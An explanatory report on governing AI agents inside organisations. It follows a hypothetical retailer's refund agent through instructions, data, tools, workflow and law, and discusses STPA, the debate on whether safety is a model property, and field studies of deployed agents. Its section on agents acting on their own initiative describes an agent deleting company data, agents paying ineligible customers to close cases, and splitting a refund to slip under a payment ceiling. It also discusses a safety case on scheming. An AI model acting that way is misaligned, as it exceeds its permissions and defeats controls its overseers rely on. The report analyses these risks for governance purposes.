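# Governing AI systems in deployment: how models behave inside organisations

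## What surrounds an AI model once an organisation puts it to work?

Banks, hospitals, shops and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score applications, answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks such as placing an order or paying a bill. They connect a trained program to their records, write instructions for it, permit it to take certain actions, and fit it into work that staff already do and the law already regulates. The result for a customer or employee depends on all of this, so a program that works exactly as its makers intended can still contribute to a bad result.

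### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into a prediction, a text or a proposed action. An AI system is a model together with the instructions, data, tools, software and interface through which people use it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two was often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers), while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For instance, a shop's recommendation model estimates what a shopper likes. The recommendation system also collects live data about the shopper and applies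 business rules, such as paid promotions, that help decide what appears on the screen. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction in recital 97 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which describes models as essential components that become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools. Tools are functions the agent can call, for example to query a database, make a payment or send an email. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the process as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Most current agents rely on a language model, which only produces text. To look up an order, the model writes a structured request, and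 ordinary software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the "harness", runs the query and places the answer in the model's next input. For similar reasons, Sun and colleagues attribute the capacity to act to the system, not the model.

Deployment is the period in which an AI system is in working use, including live pilots. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) adopt a similar definition for the US standards institute NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines these roles in similar terms. One organisation can hold both roles. For example, a company that builds its own agent on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is both the provider and the deployer of that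 system. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) attributes the legal distinction between providers and deployers to real differences in access, expertise and control.

### One refund request, layer by layer

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, and either pays the customer or passes the case to a clerk. The retailer bought the agent from a software supplier, and the agent runs on a language model that the supplier rents from an AI company.

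Real companies do much the same. Amazon's cloud business has launched customer-service agents for this job, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The Australian online retailer Kogan built its agent with the software company Salesforce. The agent takes order status directly from Kogan's SAP business software, and iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service* lists returns and warranty issues among its strong uses. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, found that customer-facing agents tended to have a narrow job, a written procedure and strict limits.

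A customer writes that an electric kettle leaks and asks for the money back. The customer bought it 45 days ago for $80. The retailer refunds faulty goods for 90 days after purchase, so the right outcome is an $80 refund.

The model receives the customer's message along with its instructions, a standing text that sets out its role, the steps to follow and the cases to pass on. Suppose a manager who wants shorter conversations adds a line telling the model to settle every request in a single reply. A customer with two recent orders then asks for a refund without giving an order number. The model would normally ask which order the customer meant, but because of the new line it refunds the latest, a $30 toaster. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar change. In April 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, added a line to its programming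 agent's instructions to keep replies short. One later evaluation showed a 3% drop with the line in place, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

The next component is the retrieved data, in this case the order record and the policy document. If the shared folder still holds last year's policy, with its 30-day limit, the agent refuses the refund. If the customer has two records, one under an old email address, the search may open the record without the kettle, and the agent will reply that no such order exists. Both answers follow correctly from the data the system supplied. Retailers also meet this problem outside refunds. Silberstein (2026), in *AI recommendations are leading to returns*, reported that product descriptions, not the technology, may be at fault for such returns.

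To pay a customer $80, the agent needs a tool and permission to use it. Permission usually takes the form of an access token, a digital key that gives software specific rights on another service. Here the payment tool expects an amount in cents, but its description doesn't specify the unit. The model enters 80, and the customer receives 80 cents. The token's limits determine how large such an error can be. If an extra zero turned the payment into $800, a token with a $200 ceiling would block it, but one with no ceiling would let it through. Security specialists call the rule behind such limits least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs.

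The software that runs the steps can also spoil a correct decision. If the payment service takes a minute to answer, the software may treat the delay as a failure and send the request again, which pays the customer twice, for a total of $160. Anthropic's programming agent had a different fault in this layer. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The layer that runs the model was unaffected.

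The software sits within a workflow, the ordered steps by which people and programs get the work done. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's AI agent that an electrical appliance is leaking. The leak may be dangerous, so the agent follows its procedure and sends the case to the product-safety queue. But the retailer merged the product-safety team with another in the spring and nobody opens that queue any more, so the customer gets no reply.

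If the case does reach a clerk, the outcome depends on how many other cases the clerk has that day. When the agent passes on one request in ten, a single clerk has 100 cases in seven hours, or a little over four minutes for each. After a bad batch of kettles, the share might rise to three in ten, which leaves 84 seconds per case. That is hardly enough time to open the photographs and check the order history, so the clerk may accept a refusal that the agent wrongly proposed in its note.

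Suppliers can change the result without the retailer doing anything. A new version of the model might pass on doubtful cases more often, which its maker could reasonably consider an improvement. If the clerk then receives 200 cases a day instead of 100, the time available for each one halves, and the retailer has a staffing problem. Suppliers can also change default settings. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its programming agent to reduce delays, then reversed the change about a month later after users reported that the product felt less intelligent.

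The final layer is the law. If the kettle had failed on day 100, the agent would have refused even if every other layer worked perfectly, because the policy stops at day 90. Consumer law may still entitle the customer to a remedy. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that in Australia, a chatbot that tells shoppers they have no remedy when they do can expose the retailer to a claim of misleading conduct. An answer can also be unlawful for reasons that have little to do with its quality. For example, an assistant from the hardware chain Bunnings gave step-by-step instructions for replacing an extension-cord plug, work that Queensland forbids unlicensed people to do.

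### What the retailer can change

Governance means the rules, decision rights, controls and checks by which an organisation directs an AI system and answers for it. For the refund agent, this means deciding who may edit the policy text, how much the agent may pay without involving a clerk, who watches the daily total, and who may switch the agent off. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, suggests one way to divide the work in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under this framework, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams define its baseline protections, and the staff who use it follow the rules and report faults. Reid and colleagues add that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it.

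Most of the repairs in the kettle case don't require retraining the model, which the retailer cannot do because the model belongs to the AI company. The retailer can delete the old policy, merge the duplicate records, put a limit on the access token, assign someone to the abandoned queue and hire a second clerk. With the supplier's help, it can also have the software check whether a payment went through before trying again.

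IMDA distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, and depends mainly on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to reach a goal, and depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A deployer has a large say in both. For example, the retailer could let the agent read orders but not pay, or let it pay only after a clerk agrees. The same model would pose quite different risks in each case.

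Some evidence from practice supports the view that a model's surroundings shape its behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's programming agent worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Among the longest 0.1% of stretches, the duration nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect jumps when new models came out if the models' ability alone had caused it. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product all contributed, but its data cannot separate these causes and come from a single product for programmers.

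A deployer has limited control over how a model behaves. Reid and colleagues write that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes of wording and misstate their confidence. A retailer can catch or contain some of these errors but cannot remove the tendency to make them, and researchers disagree about how much of a system's safety can come from outside the model. A company that buys a finished agent also has less control over it, and can see less of how it works, than if it had built the agent itself.

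### Who knows what

To set sensible limits, the retailer needs to know how the system fails, but other companies hold much of that knowledge. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), describes how the knowledge is divided. The developer of a model is aware of its limitations and known failures, but not of how customers will use it. The companies in between adapt the model to a particular job, often with less technical capacity than the developer. The organisation that finally uses the model understands its own use best, but may never hear of weaknesses that others found earlier.

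Reed and colleagues see commercial confidentiality as one reason for the silence. A supplier may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products are used together. The double payment is an example of the last case. It is normal for a payment service to be slow sometimes, and often sensible for software to repeat unanswered requests, but the combination causes problems when nothing checks for duplicates. Neumann and Singh (2026) make a similar point about a customer-service chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. Each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages, and typically no one can observe all of them and their interactions.

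These arguments rest on the structure of supply chains, but Anthropic has described the same limits first-hand, as a provider. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, most of them by agents that other companies had built on its models, Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. It also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, or see any human review that happened later in a customer's own process.

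Legal duties to share information close only part of the gap. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reports that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them only high-level documentation of the model, its development and the origin of its data. For high-risk uses such as recruitment, the Act relies on written agreements between the companies to cover the rest. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also stresses that system providers depend on model providers' assurances about a model's behaviour and limits. A refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category, so the retailer would have to rely on its contract for further information. A small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get more than the supplier offers. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and access history, and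 to narrow the agent's task or its access to sensitive data if a supplier cannot provide them.

So when the customer with the leaking kettle receives $160, the AI company's records show a sensible request for $80. The supplier's records show a delay and a second attempt, and the payment service's show two valid payments. The retailer's accounts show two refunds on one order. To find the cause, someone has to obtain and compare all four sets of records.

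## Is safety a property of the model or of the whole system?

In the double refund, the model, the payment service and the supplier's software each did what their makers intended, but the retailer still lost $80. People who work on AI safety disagree about how to prevent such losses. Many focus on training the model to behave well and testing it before release. Others hold that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing what an organisation will use it for. Which view is right affects where a retailer should spend its money and how much it should trust a supplier's assurance that a model is safe.

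### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even when every part works to specification. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of car ferries in Washington state. Some rental cars had an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries set off the devices, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a similar problem. Sensors on its legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which engineers had expected but the software's requirements didn't mention. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

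Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. This works if the parts fail independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people break these assumptions. They call safety an emergent property, meaning it arises from the interactions among the parts. They treat it as a control problem, in which something has to keep the whole system within limits, as air traffic control keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart.

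Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for predictive accuracy). They argue that good results on tests of a model's accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but don't establish that the system is safe, because the model is only one component. In one of their examples, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. In another example, US healthcare organisations used a model to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. A more accurate forecast of spending would not have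 corrected this.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes the same distinction between reliability and safety, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That follows if safety only has meaning for a particular system, since a general-purpose model has no particular use. But changes to a model may still make a difference to the systems that contain it.

### STPA and the refund agent

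Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts first list the losses that any stakeholder would find unacceptable. They also list the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, who carries them out and what information comes back. Next they go through the commands and ask when each would create a hazard. Finally, they work backwards to find how that could happen.

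The retailer's possible losses include paying money it doesn't owe, withholding money it does owe, and an injury from a faulty product. One hazard is that the refunds on an order add up to more than the customer paid. The corresponding rule for the whole system is that refunds on an order must never exceed its price. In the control structure, the refund manager sets the agent's instructions and limits. The agent sends commands to the payment service and cases to the clerk, and it receives payment confirmations and order records.

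Leveson and Thomas identify four ways a command, or "control action", can be unsafe. The table applies them to the refund agent, assuming the agent can also freeze refunds on a customer's account during a fraud check.

| Unsafe control action | Example | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A customer reports a leaking kettle, and the agent does not alert the product-safety team | Refer every report of a leak, smoke or electric shock |
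| Given when harmful | The agent pays $80 when an earlier payment of $80 has already gone through | Never pay more than the price of the order in total |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays for a $190 coffee machine before the clerk has checked the photographs | Pay only after the clerk has recorded an approval, where the policy requires one |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent keeps an account frozen for a week after the fraud team has cleared the customer | Lift the freeze within an hour of clearance |

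The last kind applies only to actions that continue over time, so it covers the freeze but not a single payment. Commands with the wrong amount belong in the second row, as when the agent paid 80 cents instead of $80. Context matters in every row. For example, an $80 payment is right the first time but wrong the second, even though the commands are identical.

To explain the double payment, the analyst looks at what information the software had when it sent the second command. Its record showed that the first payment had failed, although the money had gone out. Leveson and Thomas call such a record a process model, and they list a mismatch between it and reality as one of the standard causes of unsafe commands. Analysts also look for correct commands that nobody carries out, such as the agent's referral to the abandoned product-safety queue. In that case, the system lacked a signal to tell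 the agent that the customer was still waiting.

STPA assumes the worst case. An overpayment stays on the list even if the access token has a $200 ceiling, because someone might raise the ceiling or issue a new token without one. Analysts can rank the results by how serious the loss would be, but STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so a small retailer could end up with a long list and little idea of which problem will occur first. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus many more, and cost much less. However, they developed and teach the method, and some of these comparisons come from STPA workshops.

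### Trying the method on AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleague, but the email reveals the appointment. The calendar and email tools both work properly, and there is no attacker. The analysis produces two requirements: emails must leave out private information, and attendees must be told promptly when a meeting moves.

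Doshi and colleagues then turn the requirements into rules. Separate software checks these before each tool call, so the agent cannot ignore them. The rules block some actions, require others, allow safe ones without approval, and send doubtful ones to a person. For the refund agent, the software could block any payment that would bring an order's total refunds above its price, and require a confirmation email after each payment. It could allow small refunds that match an order and send the rest to the clerk.

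They tested the design in Alloy, a language for checking software designs automatically. Without the rules, the checker quickly found sequences of steps that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient within the design. However, the test did not involve a running agent, and the guarantee depends on private data being labelled correctly. The approach also suits agents with a narrow job, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that may do almost anything.

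A programming agent working inside the company that develops it is a more complicated case. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed such a system from public documents. In one unsafe control action they identified, the safety team orders the agent to stop too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may have identified the problem correctly but lost time in its own approval procedure, or the alert may have waited in a queue.

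Carlucci and colleagues also used a method called FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to permissions, delete alert rules that never catch anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. Switching to a new model can create a gap in monitoring immediately, because the monitoring is still based on the old model's behaviour. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that the problems occur in any company, and they accept that other analysts would probably draw the system differently and find different hazards.

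AI tools for safety analysis need the same scrutiny. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four kinds of unsafe control action to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed before errors are resolved.

### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, which is mainly about misuse. Their central premise is that harm depends on context the model cannot see. For instance, a phishing email may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text reads like an ordinary work email, and the harmful part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer therefore could not stop a model from writing phishing emails without also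 stopping it from writing ordinary ones.

They make the same argument about disinformation. Even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. With biological weapons, most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists.

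Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses protect against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also recommend that testers study what AI lets attackers do that they couldn't do before, since someone can always misuse a model. Outside testers should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a danger it cannot fix.

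The refund agent faces the same difficulty. It can't tell from the message "My kettle leaks" whether the customer is honest. If the retailer instructs the model to be suspicious, it will refuse refunds to some customers whose kettles do leak. Checking how many refunds the account has claimed this year would catch more fraud and annoy fewer people.

The premise is weaker for agents than for the chatbots of early 2024, because an agent can look things up. The refund agent could read the account's history if the retailer gave it a tool to do so. The deployer therefore partly decides how much a model can see. An agent still won't be able to check some facts, such as whether the kettle really leaks, and giving it access to more records creates privacy risks, as the calendar agent example shows.

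Narayanan and Kapoor think their claim also applies to accidents and bias, but less strongly. They think studying models makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. They also accept that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Their main example is sexual images of children, and another is copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

### When it helps to change the model

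Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe thinks Narayanan and Kapoor make important points but go too far in places. Sometimes it makes sense to act on the model, and sometimes on the system or the setting in which people use it. Choosing where to act takes skill and careful thought, so a general rule that excludes either is unhelpful.

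The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow are good evidence for this position. A model that refuses to produce sexual images of children is safer in almost any setting than one that complies. They also discuss intimate images of adults, where the model cannot know whether the person consented. Many developers refuse all such requests, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is worthwhile because people lose less when models can't make nude images than when they can't write emails. This suggests that missing context isn't enough to decide whether a model should refuse. The developer also has to weigh the harm that a refusal prevents against the legitimate uses it blocks.

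Regulators check that aircraft and medicines are safe in normal use, even though people can also misuse them. Similarly, an AI refund agent that invents a policy for an honest customer has a fault in normal use, and a better model would make that mistake less often in every shop that used it.

OpenAI's experience supports both sides. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI had previously trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This approach was unreliable when users hid their intent. It also worked poorly in biology and computer security, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one would help an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty, but OpenAI responded by changing the model's training to emphasise whether the answer itself is safe. Companies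 often combine the two approaches. For example, NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines safety in terms of undesirable behaviour by either a model or a system.

### Safe by what standard?

David Manheim, who studies AI risk, raises a different objection to calling a model safe. A test is informative only if it is possible to fail it. An engineer can rate a metal rod for a certain load, time and range of temperatures, and the rod fails if it bends too far within those limits. Language models have no comparable specification of what they must and must not do, or of where people may use them. Without one, Manheim argues, calling a model safe is meaningless because no result would contradict the claim. Manheim therefore regards a model as unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what it is safe for and showing that it meets a relevant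 standard.

One reader objected that the rod is equally strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Building the rod into a car without a standard may be foolish, the reader said, but only because of what the builder doesn't know. The reader added that a standard only helps if it is reasonable. Another reader went further than Manheim and said that, exotic cases aside, only the applications of models are unsafe, not the models themselves. That reader still saw some value in the tests of GPT-4 before its release, and thought they showed that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous.

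In a longer dispute, under the title *AI safety “thought” is more-or-less evenly distributed*, a critic read Manheim as dismissing such testing altogether, and added that standards have not stopped engineers in other fields from drifting into failure. Manheim replied that testing was a great idea, and said past failures show that standards are insufficient, not unnecessary. The critic then agreed that a baseline standard would be useful, provided companies don't present compliance as proof of safety.

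Manheim is right that a safety claim needs a stated limit, and a deployer can state one more easily than the developer of a general-purpose model. The retailer can require that refunds never exceed the price of the order and that every report of a leak reach a person within an hour, then test the refund agent against both rules. But a system can meet its requirements and still fail if they are incomplete, as happened with the Mars lander's software.

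### When the model acts on its own initiative

An agent can take a harmful step that nobody asked for, though much of this debate assumes that a person misuses the model or that parts of a system fit together badly. If the retailer tells the refund agent to close cases quickly, for example, the agent may sometimes pay customers who aren't entitled to a refund, because customers stop writing once they are paid. Researchers study this tendency by giving agents targets that conflict with a rule.

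The agent's surroundings still determine how much damage it can do. An agent can delete a company's data, as one did at the software company PocketOS, only if its permissions allow it. The model's disposition, meaning its tendency to take such steps, determines how often it tests those limits. Suppose two hypothetical models each handle the retailer's 1,000 requests a day. One attempts an improper payment in 1 of every 10,000 requests and the other in 1 of every 100, and a separate check stops 99 out of 100 attempts. An improper payment gets through about once in 1,000 days with the first model and about once in ten days with the second. In both cases, a $200 ceiling on the access token limits each loss.

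This calculation assumes that the check works equally well against both models, the kind of assumption Leveson warns about. An agent might get around the ceiling by splitting an improper $300 refund into two payments of $150. The check would then work less well against the model that attempts more improper refunds. Carlucci and colleagues note a related limit of FRAM, which assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions and not working against the controls. An analysis of the whole system therefore needs information about the model's behaviour.

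Google DeepMind wrote a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that one of its models was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats this as a claim about what the deployed system could do, rather than about the model alone. The outside reviewers wanted to know where the system stores knowledge about its own situation, where its goals come from and where planning takes place. They had no adequate description of the system, so they built one from the information available.

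Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how often a model attempts forbidden actions, whether it does so more in real use than in tests, and how well external limits hold when the model tries to get around them. The answers may differ between models and between versions of the same model. Researchers can also study whether AI adds much to what an attacker could already do, and Narayanan and Kapoor want them to answer that question separately for each kind of misuse.

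Other disagreements are about how much effort to put into the model and how much into the safeguards around it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on models useless, Kroll and colleagues consider good components necessary, and O'Keefe accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model. The right balance depends partly on who is doing the work. An AI company that makes its model less likely to take forbidden steps helps all its customers at once. The retailer can lower the payment ceiling right away. It can also choose between models, after asking the supplier how often each one attempted an improper payment in tests with the retailer's own refund policy.

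## How do organisations run AI systems in practice?

Organisations that run AI agents put much of their effort into the system around the model. They usually give the agent a fixed sequence of tasks, let it take a few steps on its own, and have people check the results. The most detailed evidence comes from two 2025 field studies, one of teams that build agents and the other of organisations that use many kinds of AI.

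### Ten steps, then a person

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems. The main survey results cover only the 86 respondents who worked on agents in production or in a live pilot. The agents discussed in the interviews also had real users. One processes insurance claims, another helps engineers diagnose computer failures, and a third rewrites code for a new version of the data-processing program Spark.

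The paper's abstract puts survey and interview figures side by side. The table shows where the main ones come from.

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | Survey, 60 answers |
| People check the agent's outputs | 74% | Survey, 31 answers |
| Users can wait minutes or longer for a result | 66% | Survey, 53 answers |
| The team uses a model as supplied, without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 cases |
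| The team has no formal benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) | 75% | 15 of 20 cases |
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 cases |

Many respondents skipped questions, so some of the survey figures describe only about 30 systems. Respondents could choose several evaluation methods, and 52% said a language model graded the agent's outputs. Pan and colleagues write that most teams depend primarily on human evaluation, but the 74% figure shows only that most teams use it. The interviews give some support to the stronger claim, since every team that used a model as a judge also had people review the outputs.

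Neither the survey nor the interviews can be taken to represent all companies that use agents. Pan and colleagues found their interviewees through professional networks and technical events about agents, and 15 of the 20 cases come from well-established organisations. In the survey, 61% of deployed agents used an outside software framework, but 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own.

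Pan and colleagues found that prototypes and research systems take more steps on their own than deployed agents do. This may be because teams tighten the limits before release, or because the more ambitious agents never reach users. In a summary for the paper's 2026 conference version, the researchers call the best agents "deliberately simple", but they did not measure which agents worked best.

In most of the cases, the team decided the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but can't change their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where automatic tests checked its code.

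Teams also restrict what an agent can change. Six let their agents read data but not alter it, and three kept theirs in sandboxes or simulations. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but said the agent could get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

Of 29 respondents, the largest share (38%) ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their hardest problem. Compliance and user trust came first for 17%, and transparency and governance for 3%, or one respondent. About half of deployed agents serve the organisation's own employees, who can often correct a mistake before it reaches a customer. This may explain why transparency and governance ranked so low.

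### Why long runs fail more often

Interviewed teams said they limited the number of steps agents took because problems were complex, agents' plans varied from one run to the next, and long runs took time. Adding steps can also make a task much more likely to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, and one failed step spoils the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. With 1,000 refund requests a day, about 183 would go wrong at 10 steps each and about 636 at 50.

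A person who checks the work every 10 steps can limit the work lost to errors. In a 50-step task, on average about one of the five 10-step blocks will contain an error. If the person notices it, the agent has to repeat only that block.

The same formula gives the longest task an agent has an even chance of finishing. This is about 34 steps at a 98% success rate per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains on single steps still matter because they can make much longer runs possible, even when they hardly show in a short test.

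The steps of a real agent's task depend on each other in several ways, some of which make success more likely. For example, an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how its programming agent, Codex, plans a change, edits the code, runs tests and repairs what fails. If tests caught half of all errors and the agent fixed them, the success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99%, and the chance of finishing 50 steps from 36% to about 60%. Programmers have such tests, but many other users of agents don't. The team behind the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

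Errors can also make later steps worse, because the agent builds on a wrong result. Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The tasks were artificial and most of the models were small or old, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current agents.

A third complication is that some tasks are harder than others. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's failure rate stays constant over the length of a task, measured by the time a person would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on.

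Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose the refund agent never fails on half of its requests, while on the other half each step succeeds 96% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 98%, but 56% of 50-step tasks succeed instead of 36%. The runs that last longest are mostly the easy ones, so the failure rate seems to fall during a task even though it is constant for each request.

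Running each task twice helps distinguish the two explanations. In this example, both attempts succeed on 51% of the 50-step requests. If all requests were equally hard and the overall success rate were unchanged, both would succeed on only 32%. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. For five leading models in an older release of the data, the results were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In a newer release, the conclusion depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method also assumes that a long task resembles a short one that continues for longer, an assumption that cannot be checked with these data.

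Finally, many failures can share one cause. If the shared folder still holds last year's refund policy, the agent will make the same mistake on every request that depends on that policy, and a limit of 10 steps won't prevent this.

### Time, people, data, software and money

How long users are willing to wait strongly affects design. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could accept slow answers, because the alternative was often hours or days of human work. Some collected requests and ran them hourly or overnight, which leaves time for a person to review the results. The other five needed answers immediately, and two teams building voice agents struggled to keep up with ordinary conversation. One team prepared a list of common requests with the right actions for each, so its agent didn't have to work out a new answer every time. A refund agent that replies by email can wait for a clerk, but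 one that answers the phone can't easily do so.

Staff time limits how well a team can test its agent. In regulated fields, public examples are scarce, and experts may spend months collecting and labelling their own. When a team makes a different version for each client, a test for one client may not suit the next. Many teams therefore compare versions in live use and rely on feedback. This takes less preparation but exposes users to errors.

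Data rules affect both contracts and software. In the survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieve confidential or sensitive data. A healthcare team signed agreements that forbid its model provider from training on patient records. Some companies also ban certain outside software for security reasons, which is one reason teams write their own.

An agent has to work with the organisation's existing software. One interviewed team built a layer of simplified commands between its agent and the live systems, so the agent never handled them directly. Scattered data is harder to deal with. In Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026), only 17% of respondents had a single view of their networks, applications, devices and cloud services. At the other respondents' companies, an agent looking for the cause of a failure may see only part of the evidence.

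These obstacles slow the move from trial to regular use. Deloitte surveyed more than 3,200 leaders in late 2025, and a quarter said their organisations had moved a significant share of experiments into production (Help Net Security, *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*, 2026). Respondents described integration, security reviews and compliance checks as central to that step.

Cost matters more as use grows. When 32,000 Cisco employees began to work with agents, the company did not know how much computing they would need. Inc. Russia reports that each manager now has a budget for tokens, the word fragments suppliers usually charge for, and can switch off agents that aren't worth what they cost. The consultancy Bain recommends matching a model's price and ability to the task, according to Semafor's *AI costs rising for businesses*. The retailer could use a cheap model to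 report order status and a more expensive one for disputed refunds, but it would then have to test and maintain two models.

Some teams keep an old model running after a better one comes out, because the new one may break a workflow built around how the old one behaves. Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that assists with software development. Suppose the retailer's software starts a payment when the last line of the model's answer is the word "refund". If a new model adds a polite closing sentence, the payments stop, even though the new model's decisions are just as good.

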